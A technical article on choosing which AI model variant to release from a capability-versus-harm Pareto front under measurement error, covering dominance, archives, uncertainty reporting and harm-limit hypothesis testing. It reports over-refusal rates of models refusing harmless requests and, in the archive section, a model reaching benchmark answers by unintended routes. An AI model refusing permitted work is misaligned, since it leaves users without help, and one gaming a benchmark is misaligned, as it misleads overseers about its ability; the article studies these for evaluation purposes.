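# Choosing which AI model variant to release from a Pareto front of capability and harm when both are measured with error

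## Model variants, capability and harm scores, and the Pareto front

A model variant is one releasable version of an AI model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually finish a training effort with several variants, sometimes many, that share most of their history, and they have to decide which one to release. The decision is hard because one variant is rarely both the most useful and the least harmful. Variants that solve more of users' tasks often also give more help to people who want to do damage.

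A standard first step in multi-objective optimisation, the study of choices with several goals at once, is to discard every variant that another beats on one score and at least matches on the other. The remaining variants form the Pareto front, and the developer must still choose among them. Because test scores contain errors, the developer may discard a good variant or release one that only looked good.

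### Where variants come from

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots, and could in principle release any of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 describes tests on several snapshots during training. Anthropic judges catastrophic risk from both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. In *Safin-1.5* (2026), the Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory compares versions as part of training. Each round produces candidate updates, and the team keeps the one with the largest safety gain among those that pass a check on harmless requests and instruction following.

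A merge averages the weights of two or more trained models. It needs no further training, so a developer can vary the proportions and produce as many variants as it has time to test. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) mentions two systematic methods. MAP estimates the Pareto front over merging proportions, and Pareto Merging learns a different trade-off for each stated preference. The model released in *PAN 2* (2026), a world model that simulates how a scene will unfold, is a merge of 70% one checkpoint and 30% a checkpoint from the next training stage.

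Developers also produce variants by changing the rewards used in training. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained search agents with rewards for safety and helpfulness, and trained one version without the helpfulness reward. That version refused more than twice as often as the version with both rewards on 300 prompts from a test of unnecessary refusals.

A developer can create variants without changing the weights by adding safeguards, such as a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) or a filter that blocks certain requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for the same weights with and without the system prompt of the company's consumer chat site. With the prompt, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The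 two configurations count as different variants when choosing what to release. A developer can also release both, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes for one model under two levels of safeguards.

### A family with a dial

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained a family of variants that differ in one setting only. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and used pairs of responses to the same prompt, with labels for which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation, trains the model to favour the more helpful response, and pushes harder or softer depending on how harmless that response is. For each pair it computes

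z = [βd − (1 − w)m] / w

and training then lowers the loss −log σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. The quantity d is how much more the model has come to favour the helpful response than the starting model did, and β is a constant that limits how far the model drifts. The quantity m is the helpful response's lead in harmlessness, according to a separate scoring model. The objective weight w is the dial. At w = 1 the term with m drops out and only helpfulness counts. At lower weights, a helpful response that is also harmless has a positive m, which makes z smaller and the loss larger, so training pushes harder towards it. A helpful response that is less harmless than its rival gets a weaker push. At w = 0 the formula breaks down, and Tsoi and Dönmez used a model trained on harmlessness alone.

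They then scored the answers of each model on 700 held-out items with two further scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm.

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness score (higher is better) | Harm cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −2.24 | −2.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 |
| 1.0 | 8.48 | 13.20 |

Every increase in weight made the model more helpful and more harmful. The scores come from models that imitate human judgement, and they have no natural unit. Helpfulness here is not quite the same as capability, since nobody checked whether the answers solved a task. Each weight had only one training run, and all runs used the same seven-billion-parameter model. The table is good evidence that changing a single training setting can produce a family of variants whose helpfulness and harm rise together, but only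 weak evidence of how steep the trade-off would be in a large current model.

### What the two scores measure

A capability score is the share of useful tasks that a variant solves, so higher is better. The tasks may be programming problems, questions with known answers or office work. A harm rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful response, so lower is better. Another language model or, less often, a person labels each response as harmful if it provides the requested help.

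A variant that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero but is useless, so refusals of harmless requests, or over-refusals, must count against a variant somewhere other than in the harm rate. A high over-refusal rate does not guarantee low harm. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one benchmark and still gave harmful responses to 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful responses to 0.16% of harmful ones. These models come from different developers and were trained differently, so the lack of correlation across them does not rule out a trade-off among the variants of one model, such as the one Tsoi and Dönmez found. A developer still has to measure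 both rates, because neither can be inferred from the other.

The simplest remedy is to count a refused task as unsolved, so that over-refusal lowers the capability score. This works only if the useful tasks include some that sound dangerous. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared add-on defences for language models and found over-refusal consistently worse on XSTest, which includes safe prompts with alarming wording, than on safe prompts from the more general Open Assistant collection. A task set of algebra and spreadsheets would miss most over-refusal. Another remedy is to report over-refusal as a third measure. Some researchers instead combine warranted and unwarranted refusals into one number, like the F1 score in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026). The running example below counts refusals of useful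 tasks as failures.

### Dominance and the front

Write c(x) for the capability score of variant x and h(x) for its harm rate. Variant x dominates variant y if

c(x) ≥ c(y) and h(x) ≤ h(y), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

Variant x dominates variant y if x is at least as good as y on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front of a set of variants consists of those that no other variant in the set dominates. The definition extends to any number of measures. The front tends to grow as measures are added, because it becomes harder for one variant to match another on all of them.

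The argument for discarding dominated variants is strong because it makes few assumptions. It doesn't require a judgment about how bad a harmful response is compared with an unsolved task. Anyone who prefers more capability and less harm, whatever weight they give each, would swap y for x. The argument does assume that the scores are correct and cover everything that matters. A dominated variant may be worth keeping because it is much cheaper to run, for example, but then cost should have been one of the measures.

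None of the six Tsoi and Dönmez models in the table dominates another. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained five models directly at the weights in between (0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9) and made five merges, each from the two neighbours of one of those weights. Four of the sixteen models are dominated, all of them among the five trained at the in-between weights, which leaves twelve on the Pareto front. For instance, the model at weight 0.7 has a helpfulness score of 3.54 and a harm cost of 10.58, and the model at 0.6 is better on both. The model at 0.3 is worse on both than the merge of its neighbours. Since there was only one run per weight, some of the four may be dominated because of an unlucky run, and a second run could put them back on the front.

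Removing dominated variants will not eliminate the one that refuses everything. Its harm rate is zero, so only another variant with a harm rate of zero could dominate it, and it sits at the low-harm end of the front. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses the same problem in ranking candidate corrections of an AI agent's mistakes. It sets minimum scores for usefulness and for avoiding over-refusal, removes corrections that consist only of a refusal, and computes the front from the rest.

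### Six variants

Suppose a developer has six variants of one model, A to F. It tests each variant on the same 1,000 useful tasks and 1,000 harmful prompts. These items make up the selection set, which the developer uses to find the Pareto front and pick a variant. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Variant | Capability score | Harmful responses (of 1,000) | Harm rate | On the measured front? |
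|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 4 | 0.4% | Yes |
| B | 66% | 8 | 0.8% | Yes |
| C | 70% | 11 | 1.1% | Yes |
| D | 69% | 20 | 2.0% | No: C dominates it |
| E | 74% | 29 | 2.9% | Yes |
| F | 75% | 58 | 5.8% | Yes |

C solves more tasks than D (70% against 69%) and gives fewer harmful responses (11 against 20), so C dominates D. In order of increasing capability, the five variants other than D are A, B, C, E and F. Their harm rates rise in the same order, so none of the five dominates another. D doesn't dominate any of them either, because only A and B are less capable than D, and both are less harmful. The front is therefore A, B, C, E and F.

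The Pareto front computed from test scores is the measured front. The true front is the one that error-free scores would give, and nobody can observe it. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports eleven checkpoints, from a series of training runs, that beat an existing safety instruction on both attack success and over-refusal. On held-out prompts, ten of the eleven still beat it on both measures, but one did not.

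### Two kinds of error

Sampling error is the luck of which items were drawn. The 1,000 harmful prompts stand in for a much larger population of prompts that users might send, and a different 1,000 would have given C a somewhat different count. The standard error is the typical size of this luck. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts it is √(p(1 − p)/n). C has p = 0.011 and n = 1,000, so its standard error is

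√(0.011 × 0.989 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0033.

C's measured harm rate is 1.1%, plus or minus 0.33 percentage points. That error is nearly a third of the rate, and the range includes B's measured rate of 0.8%. Testing four times as many prompts would halve the error. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, so the real error is larger if many of them reword the same request.

Developers sometimes release variants based on leads that sampling error could explain. In *PAN 2*, reviewers compared the released merge with two other merges. The released merge came first, 17.7 points ahead of the runner-up on the Elo scale (a rating computed from pairwise comparisons, as in chess), but the 95% interval for that lead ran from −34.1 to 90.8, so the runner-up may well be the better model.

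A longer test does not shrink systematic error, because the error goes in the same direction each time. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request test conservatively to see more kinds of failure. Many of Fable 5.1's responses about illegal drugs discouraged their use but still failed because they contained procedural detail. Adding more prompts would not remove this overcount. The variants keep their order if the overcount affects them all equally, but may not if one variant writes longer answers. The choice of grader can matter as well. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, which largely agreed about over-refusals but differed substantially about which responses were harmful.

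A systematic error can even create the appearance of a trade-off. In another experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez used labels assigned by GPT-4 to train models for helpfulness together with honesty, instruction following or truthfulness. Every model scored below its starting model on the second objective, but the models were also writing very long, repetitive answers. Tsoi and Dönmez then ran the same weights with a setting that suppresses repetition. Answers became 59% shorter on average, and scores for honesty and instruction following rose above those of the starting model, though truthfulness stayed below. Because the same scoring model graded both runs, it remains unclear whether the answers improved or the scoring model had been penalizing repetition. A front drawn from the first set of scores would have shown a conflict between objectives that came at least partly from how the models generated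 text.

Even with perfect scores, the developer in the example would have to choose one of five candidates to release. Going from C to E adds four points of capability and 1.8 points to the harm rate, while going from E to F adds only one point of capability and 2.9 points to the harm rate. Dominance does not determine whether either step is worth taking, because that depends on how much harm a decision maker will accept and what the extra capability is worth. The main views on release differ over who should make that judgement and in what form.

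## What to store about each variant and how to report the front

Whoever makes that judgement works from an archive, the stored record of variants and their results from which the developer computes the front. The developer also needs the archive after release. If users start getting harmful responses, the developer will want to know whether the tests gave any warning and whether another variant would have done better, which a chart of the front alone can't show.

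### What an archive entry needs

The table gives a possible entry for variant C from the running example. Its details are invented, like all the numbers in that example.

| Field | Entry for variant C | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights identifier | Digest of the weights file; parents and proportions if C is a merge | Confirming that the released model is the tested one |
| Safeguard configuration | System prompt version 3, request filter on | Telling apart variants that share weights |
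| Test version | Useful tasks version 2, harmful prompts version 5 | Comparing only scores from the same test |
| Grader | Grading model, its version and its instructions | Regrading old responses |
| Per-prompt results | 2,000 responses with their labels | Correcting scores and finding patterns in failures |
| Sample sizes | 1,000 tasks and 1,000 prompts, one response each | Computing standard errors |
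| Date | Day of the test run | Establishing what the developer knew when it chose |

A digest is a short string that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. It does not cover safeguards, which need their own field. Claude Fable 5.1 would have the same digest with and without its consumer system prompt, even though its harm rates in the two cases are very different.

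Per-prompt results take up the most storage, but without them a developer cannot correct a total unless it reruns the test. Anthropic revised several scores in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after publishing it in February 2026. An improved check for cheating had found three more answers on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts, that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic marked them wrong and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73% without rerunning the test. It re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so its score now rests on a stricter check than the others. The difference is tiny here, but in an archive the grader field would at least show that the checks differed. Per-prompt results also let a developer make a paired comparison of two variants, which is usually more precise than comparing totals.

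### The update rule and its limits

Suppose the archive holds some variants, none of which dominates another, and the developer has just tested a new one. The standard update rule has two steps:

1. Compare the newcomer with every member. If any member dominates it, leave it out and stop.
2. Otherwise add the newcomer, and delete every member that it dominates.

If the developer tests D first and then A, B, C, E and F, they add D, A and B to the archive, replace D with C, and then add E and F. Any other order would give the same five members. When scores are free of error, the developer can delete D without loss because C dominates everything that D dominates.

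The rule comes from evolutionary optimisation, in which a program generates thousands of candidate designs by altering and recombining earlier ones. Comparing each new design with every stored one takes time (Fieldsend, Everson and Singh, 2003, *Using Unconstrained Elite Archives for Multi-Objective Optimisation*), so many programs cap the size of the archive. Everson, Fieldsend and Singh (2002), in *Full Elite-Sets for Multi-objective Optimisation*, showed that a cap can make the estimated front oscillate and shrink. If a program deletes a front member to make room, a worse design that the deleted member dominated can later enter the archive in its place.

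Epsilon-dominance limits the archive without this drift. Laumanns, Thiele and colleagues (2002), in *Combining convergence and diversity in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*, built archiving rules on it. The idea is to ignore differences smaller than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of ε₁ for capability and ε₂ for harm, variant x epsilon-dominates variant y if

c(x) + ε₁ ≥ c(y) and h(x) − ε₂ ≤ h(y).

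To apply this, the program divides the chart of capability against harm into boxes ε₁ wide and ε₂ high. It keeps at most one variant per box and deletes any variant whose box is dominated by another occupied box. Within a box, a new variant replaces the stored one only if it dominates it. Every variant tested is then epsilon-dominated by some variant in the archive, so the developer never loses more than the tolerance on either measure.

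With tolerances of 2 points for capability and 0.2 points for harm, the archive in the example keeps A, B, C and E. It drops F because E is only one point less capable and has half the harm rate. The archive can hold at most one variant for each two-point band of capability, or about 50 variants in total, however many the developer tests.

A developer choosing what to release has far fewer variants than an evolutionary program has designs, and a computer can compare hundreds of them in a moment. Storage for the weights is more likely to be the limit. Epsilon-dominance is a reasonable guide to which weights to delete, provided the decision maker agrees to the tolerances, because once F's weights are deleted, someone who badly wanted its extra point of capability can't have it. The test records are small by comparison, so there is little reason to delete any of them.

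### Lucky newcomers

The tolerance guarantee and the claim that deletion does no damage both apply to recorded scores, which contain measurement error. Suppose the developer tests a seventh variant, G, whose error-free scores would be 69.5% for capability and 1.4% for harm. If C's recorded scores of 70% and 1.1% are exactly right, C is better on both measures. Yet in a test with 1,000 items of each kind, G has about a one in ten chance of scoring well enough to dominate C. The update rule would then delete C and keep the worse variant. C's recorded scores stay fixed while each new variant is measured with its own independent error, so after ten variants like G, the chance that at least one had caused C to be deleted would be about two in three.

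Fieldsend and Everson, in *Multi-objective optimisation in the presence of uncertainty*, describe this problem and the reverse, in which a new design with unlucky scores fails to enter an archive where it belongs. The final archive may also show a front better than any design can achieve. In a later paper, *The Rolling Tide Evolutionary Algorithm* (2014), they added random noise to ten standard test problems and ran four widely used optimisation programs on them. They tracked the typical distance between the scores in the archive and the noise-free scores of the same designs. This distance started at about what the noise alone would produce, then rose quickly because the archive was filling up with designs that had lucky scores.

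### How sure is it that C dominates D?

C beat D by one point of capability and 0.9 points of harm. Fieldsend and Everson give a formula for the probability that such a lead is real, building on earlier work by Hughes. If errors on the two measures are independent, the probability that C dominates D is the product of two probabilities: that C is truly more capable and that C is truly less harmful. If the errors also follow a normal distribution and nothing was known about the variants before the test, each of these is

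Φ(lead / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two variants' scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a lead measured in standard errors into a probability.

For capability, the standard errors are 1.45 and 1.46 points, which combine to 2.06. A lead of 1 point is 0.49 of that, giving a probability of 0.686. For harm, the standard errors are 0.33 and 0.44 points, which combine to 0.55. The lead of 0.9 points is 1.63 times as large, giving 0.948. The results are

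- C dominates D: 0.686 × 0.948 ≈ 0.65
- D dominates C: 0.314 × 0.052 ≈ 0.02
- neither dominates the other: about 0.33.

Nearly all of the last case's probability comes from D being both more capable and more harmful than C, which has a probability of about 0.30. D would then offer a trade-off that C does not. That chance is substantial, so the developer should keep D on file after the test.

These figures depend on treating errors as independent, which is only an approximation. All six variants took the same tests, so the errors for C and D are probably correlated. A variant's errors on capability and harm can also be correlated with each other. Trappler, Helbert and Le Riche (2025), in *Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties using Conditional Pareto Fronts*, point out that two designs with the same average and spread on each objective can still differ in how often they are on the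 front. A design is more likely to be on the front if disturbances tend to improve one objective while worsening the other. This would happen with an AI model whose refusal rate varies between runs, since more refusals lower both the harm rate and the capability score.

Fieldsend and Everson also use the probabilities to decide which variants the archive keeps. For each variant, the program adds up the probabilities that each archive member dominates it. At a chosen confidence level α, a new variant enters if its sum is below 1 − α, and a member leaves once its sum reaches α. D's sum is 0.82, made up of 0.651 from C, 0.096 from E, 0.075 from B and almost nothing from A and F. With α at 0.95, D would stay if the developer had tested it first, because 0.82 is below 0.95. If the developer had tested it last, the program would have rejected it, because 0.82 is above 0.05. This dependence on order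 is awkward for a record meant to justify a decision, and the developer can remove it by keeping every entry and recomputing the front when needed.

### Archives that re-measure their members

The rolling tide algorithm of Fieldsend and Everson keeps every design it tests and corrects their scores as it runs. After testing each new design, it picks the front member with the fewest measurements, measures it again and averages the results. If a member's early measurements were too good, its average tends to get worse, and designs that it had kept off the front can return. Some earlier programs also re-measured front members, but by the time a member's score dropped, they had discarded the designs that could have replaced it.

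Storing everything requires few extra comparisons. For each design off the front, the algorithm records one design that dominates it, and rechecks the dominated design only after re-measuring the recorded one. On average this meant checking three or four designs per re-measurement. Towards the end of a run, the algorithm stops generating designs and only re-measures. Fieldsend and Everson compared the algorithm with four other noise-tolerant programs on 70 versions of the ten test problems, with different kinds and amounts of noise, and found it competitive across the range.

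The method needs two changes before a developer could use it for model variants. First, each re-measurement has to use new prompts, because the method assumes that measurement errors are independent. Running C again on the same 1,000 harmful prompts would average out the randomness in C's responses but not the error from the choice of prompts. Second, the developer should re-measure D as well, although the algorithm re-measures only front members. The algorithm can correct a lucky score that put a design on the front, but not an unlucky score that kept one off it. This hardly matters in a search through thousands of designs, because a similar design will probably come along, but a developer with six variants has no such replacement for D.

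Scores can change for reasons other than noise. In *Efficiently Identifying Pareto Solutions when Objective Values Change*, Fieldsend and Everson note that a design can leave the front because its own score got worse, even when no new design has been added, and that a dominated design can join the front. A new grader or a stricter check for cheating could likewise move model variants on or off the front. After such a change, the developer should regrade every stored response, including those from variants off the front.

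### Reporting an uncertain front

The simplest report gives each variant a range for capability and harm. The table does this for the six variants and adds the probability that each is on the true front, calculated with the same assumptions as before.

| Variant | Capability, 95% range | Harm rate, 95% range | Probability of being on the true front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59–65% | 0.2–1.0% | 86% |
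| B | 63–69% | 0.4–1.6% | 74% |
| C | 67–73% | 0.6–2.0% | 96% |
| D | 66–72% | 1.3–3.1% | 31% |
| E | 71–77% | 2.0–4.1% | 97% |
| F | 72–78% | 4.5–7.4% | 69% |

Error bars are easy to draw and familiar to most readers, but they need some care at low rates. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reports that the model refused 0.02% ± 0.04% of harmless requests, a range that extends below zero. The table uses Wilson's method, which avoids this. The larger drawback is that readers comparing two variants must combine four ranges by eye, and few people looking at the ranges for E and F would guess that E has a 30% chance of dominating F.

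The last column saves them that work by giving each variant's estimated probability of being on the front. Trappler and colleagues propose this kind of probability as a measure of how robust a design is. Ghasemzadeh and van Beek's *NOSTRA* (2025) describes a program that groups designs by this probability and concentrates further experiments on the most promising group. In the example, the column shows that F's place on the front is far from secure, because it rests on a one-point lead in capability. The yes-or-no labels in the previous section, which put F on the front and D off it, didn't show this.

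The probability can mislead when two variants are nearly identical. If another variant had the same scores as C, each would have a one in four chance of dominating the other, and both would look less secure than C does now, although the developer would be no worse off. The probability also doesn't show how much better or worse a variant might be. A report should therefore print it beside the ranges.

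Some reviewers will want a guarantee that the report has not left out a good variant, and *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (Zhao and Eckman, 2026) provides one. The procedure draws a box around each variant's scores, wide enough that all the boxes together contain the true scores with, say, 95% probability. It then removes a variant only if the worst scores in another variant's box dominate the best scores in the removed variant's box. With at least 95% probability, the remaining variants include every member of the true front. The boxes also give an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the front, and the band between them contains the whole true front with the same confidence.

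To give this guarantee for six variants and two measures, the procedure has to put each side of a box about 2.86 standard errors from the measured score. D's best plausible capability is then 73.2% and C's worst is 65.9%, so D survives, as do the other five variants. If the measured rates stayed the same, the developer would need around 70,000 useful tasks per variant before the procedure could use C's scores to remove D. Many options also survived in Zhao and Eckman's experiment, which simulated 1,001 ways of dividing waiting space in a queueing network, 50 times each, and compared them on customers' waiting time and servers' idle time. On average about 740 options survived, although only 72 were truly on the front. All 72 survived in each of 1,000 repetitions, well above the guaranteed 95%, which suggests that the procedure is more cautious than it needs to be. Many of the options were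 also very close to the front. Screening is useful for removing clearly inferior variants, but it will rarely produce a short list from a test of ordinary size.

A report can also describe the uncertainty of the front as a whole. In *Random Pareto front surfaces*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024) start from a reference point that is worse than the options of interest on every measure. They draw lines from it in all directions that improve every measure and record how far each line travels before it crosses the front. Suppose the reference point is 60% capability and a 6% harm rate, and each step along a line adds two points of capability and removes one point of harm. C's capability is 10 points higher than the reference point and its harm rate is 4.9 points lower, so it reaches min(10/2, 4.9/1) = 4.9 steps. D reaches 4.0 steps and none of the others gets past 3.1, so the front crosses this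 line at C's distance of 4.9 steps.

A developer could draw thousands of plausible sets of true scores, compute this distance for each, and plot the median with an upper and a lower quantile. Repeating this in every direction shows which trade-offs are available and how certain they are. The plot suits a family like the one Tsoi and Dönmez trained, where a developer can adjust a setting almost freely to produce new variants. It is less helpful with six fixed variants, because the decision maker has to release one of them and the plot does not show which variant produces each part of the curve. The table of ranges and probabilities is the better report for a choice among a handful of variants.

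### Two published records

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) published the weights of 145 checkpoints from Pareto fronts in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*. The models are image classifiers trained so that a program can prove, for many images, that small changes to the image will not change the classifier's answer. This training usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, so the fronts show the trade-off between accuracy and provable robustness. An accompanying list gives each checkpoint's experimental details, accuracies, file size and digest. The number of images the program can prove safe depends on its computation budget, so Kaulen and colleagues fixed one budget for each combination of dataset and network and left out fronts computed with other budgets. The test-version field makes this kind of exclusion possible. The repository holds only front members, so anyone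 who found an error in the scores could remove a checkpoint from a front but could not restore one that the error had kept off.

Developers of large language models disclose much less about the variants they did not release. According to the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested multiple snapshots with broad safety training, multiple "helpful-only" snapshots without harmlessness training, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on tests of hacking or autonomy. Anthropic counted every snapshot's scores in its final assessment of dangerous capabilities. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic adds that many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest, while most other results describe the released model.

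Taking the highest score across snapshots makes sense for judging the worst that a model might do, because luck and differences between snapshots then push the estimate towards caution, but it doesn't help in checking a choice among variants. A row that combines one snapshot's biology score with another's hacking score doesn't describe any single model, so it can't go on a front. The cards' accounts of snapshot testing also omit how many snapshots there were, when Anthropic saved them and how each one scored, so readers can't tell whether one of them was safer than the released model and almost as capable.

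Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold snapshot scores on weapons-related tests. The case for withholding ordinary harm and over-refusal rates is weaker, since it already publishes them with margins of error for released models. A table of those two rates and a few capability scores for each safety-trained snapshot would let outsiders plot the front. The table could omit the helpful-only snapshots, since Anthropic made them for testing.

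## Setting a harm limit and taking the most capable variant that meets it

One way to make the judgement is for the decision maker to set a harm limit, the highest harm rate they will accept, before anyone sees the test results. The developer then releases the most capable variant that meets the limit. In the running example, with a limit of 2%, the developer would choose C based on the selection-set scores, where it has a capability score of 70% and a harm rate of 1.1%. E has a higher capability score, 74%, but its harm rate of 2.9% is above the limit.

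### The case for a fixed limit

The moral argument for a harm limit concerns who bears the harm. When a model helps someone make a weapon or run a fraud, the victims usually gained nothing from the model's extra capability and never agreed to the risk. If a rule adds users' gains to victims' losses, a large enough gain can justify almost any loss. Under medical ethics, by contrast, researchers may not expose unwilling patients to serious danger, however many others would benefit. A harm limit gives potential victims similar protection. The argument is strongest for severe and irreversible harms. It is much weaker for minor ones, such as an offensive joke, because most people would accept some minor harm in exchange for more capability.

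The practical argument for a harm limit is that it can be written down before the developer compares finished variants. By the time of that comparison, the developer has paid for the training, it may have promised customers a release date, and a competitor may have just released a better model. Everyone involved can also see which variant each decision rule would select. Without a limit, someone who wants E instead of C only has to claim that avoiding a point of harm is worth less than 2.2 points of capability (4 ÷ 1.8), and no test result can refute that. If a limit is already in writing, they have to argue openly for raising it.

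METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, would make a change to the harm limit slow and visible. A committee has to approve any update at least two weeks before the developer adopts it, and the developer publishes the new version with a log of changes. An outside auditor who has the limit and the test results can also check fairly easily whether the developer followed its rule, without knowing how the developer values capability.

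### Why a score below the limit is not enough

A variant can meet a 2% harm limit by luck. If its true harm rate is 2.5%, a test of 1,000 prompts will produce 20 or fewer harmful responses about 18% of the time. A developer with many variants is likely to have a few lucky ones, and the rule tends to favour them because more harmful variants are usually more capable.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of hypothesis testing. Their method assumes that each variant is over the limit until the data give strong evidence against it. For a variant x with true harm rate h(x) and a harm limit α, the null hypothesis is

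h(x) > α.

The developer runs the variant on n prompts, counts the harmful responses, k, and computes a p-value. For yes-or-no labels, this is the probability of getting k or fewer harmful responses if the true harm rate were exactly α:

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

where Bin(n, α) is the number of harmful responses in n independent prompts that each have probability α of producing one. A variant above the limit would do this well even less often. If the developer passes a variant only when p is at most 5%, a variant over the limit therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing. With a 2% limit and 1,000 prompts, passing requires 12 or fewer harmful responses. The variant with a true harm rate of 2.5% would manage that about 0.3% of the time.

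That 5% applies to one variant. If a developer tests 20 variants that are all just over the limit, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore control the family-wise error rate, the probability that at least one over-limit variant passes, and describe several ways to keep it below a chosen level δ.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests. With δ at 5% and five variants, each variant needs a p-value of 1% or less. The correction is valid even when the variants' results are correlated, but each additional variant makes the test stricter for all the others.

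Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The developer orders the variants beforehand, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The first variant in the order that is truly over the limit has at most a probability δ of passing. If it fails, testing stops and no later variant can pass. All the variants before it are truly within the limit, so passing them is no error. The chance of wrongly passing any variant is therefore at most δ, however long the list.

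The developer must choose the order without looking at the data it will use for the tests. Any such order is valid, but a bad one can leave the developer with nothing to release. If F came first in the example, it would almost certainly fail, and testing would end there.

### Pareto Testing

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use the Pareto front to decide which variants to test and in what order. For one harm limit and one capability score, the procedure is as follows:

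1. Fix the harm limit α and the allowed error δ, and split the test items into two separate parts.
2. Score every variant on the first part and compute the measured front.
3. On the same part, compute a p-value for each front member and order the members from the lowest to the highest.
4. Test them in that order on the second part. Pass each variant whose p-value is below δ, and stop at the first failure.
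5. Release the most capable variant that passed. If none passed, release none.

The first part is the selection set, and the second is the fresh set, which the developer uses only after it has found the front.

Errors in the measured front do not weaken the guarantee. An earlier calculation showed that D may really be better than C, in which case leaving D out could leave the developer with a less capable variant. But leaving D out can't let a harmful variant through, because every variant still has to pass on the fresh set.

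The procedure also handles several limits, such as one for help with hacking and another for help with fraud. The developer computes a p-value for each limit and uses the largest, so a variant passes only if the evidence is strong enough on every limit.

### The example on fresh prompts

Suppose the developer sets a 2% harm limit and an allowed error of 5%, then tests the five Pareto-front variants on 1,000 fresh harmful prompts. The counts below, like the rest of the example, are invented. The capability scores come from the selection set.

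| Variant | Capability score | Harmful responses (of 1,000 fresh prompts) | p-value | Bonferroni, at 1% | In order, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 5 | 0.00006 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 66% | 9 | 0.005 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 70% | 12 | 0.04 | Fail | Pass |
| E | 74% | 33 | Above 0.99 | Fail | Fail; testing stops |
| F | 75% | 61 | Above 0.99 | Fail | Not tested |

All five did slightly worse than on the selection set, as one would expect if luck had helped them onto the front.

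With the Bonferroni correction, only A and B pass, so the developer releases B. The ordered test takes the variants in the order given by the selection set, which is A, B, C, E, F. The first three pass and E fails, so the developer releases C, which is four points more capable than B. Both procedures use the same fresh data and allow the same 5% error. The ordered test finds a more capable variant because the developer has already used the selection set to learn which variants are likely to pass.

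The developer could instead have picked C using the selection set and tested only C at the 5% level. That would also have led to C. But if C had given 13 harmful responses, its p-value would have been 0.064 and it would have failed, leaving the developer with no other tested variant. In the ordered test, the developer would still have had B, which had already passed.

The p-value formula also matters. The binomial formula requires yes-or-no labels. If a grader gives partial scores for severity, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the more general Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which gives larger p-values. For the counts above, these would be about 0.013 for B and 0.10 for C. The Bonferroni correction would then pass only A, while the ordered test would stop at C and select B.

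### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of fresh prompts, every variant that passes has a true harm rate of α or less. With δ = 0.05, if the developer repeated the whole fresh test many times with new prompts, at least one variant over the limit would pass in at most 5% of the repetitions.

Because the guarantee covers all the passing variants at once, the developer may choose among them however it likes. It can compare their capability on the same fresh set, although the chosen variant's score may then overstate its capability. The probability that C is under the limit also depends on what the developer believed about C before the test, so the guarantee does not mean that this probability is 95%.

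The guarantee applies to the average over all harmful prompts. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* that it does not imply equal performance in all conditions. C's 12 harmful responses, for example, might all concern the same dangerous subject. The developer could set a limit for each subject, but would need enough prompts on each. If only 100 of the prompts concerned biological weapons, a variant with no harmful responses among them would have a p-value of 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 and would still fail a 2% limit.

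The guarantee also assumes that the fresh prompts are independent draws from the population of requests the limit is meant to cover. This assumption fails if some prompts reword others or if what users ask changes after release. The guarantee further requires that nobody has used the fresh prompts to train, select or order the variants, and that the developer fixes α and δ before seeing the fresh results.

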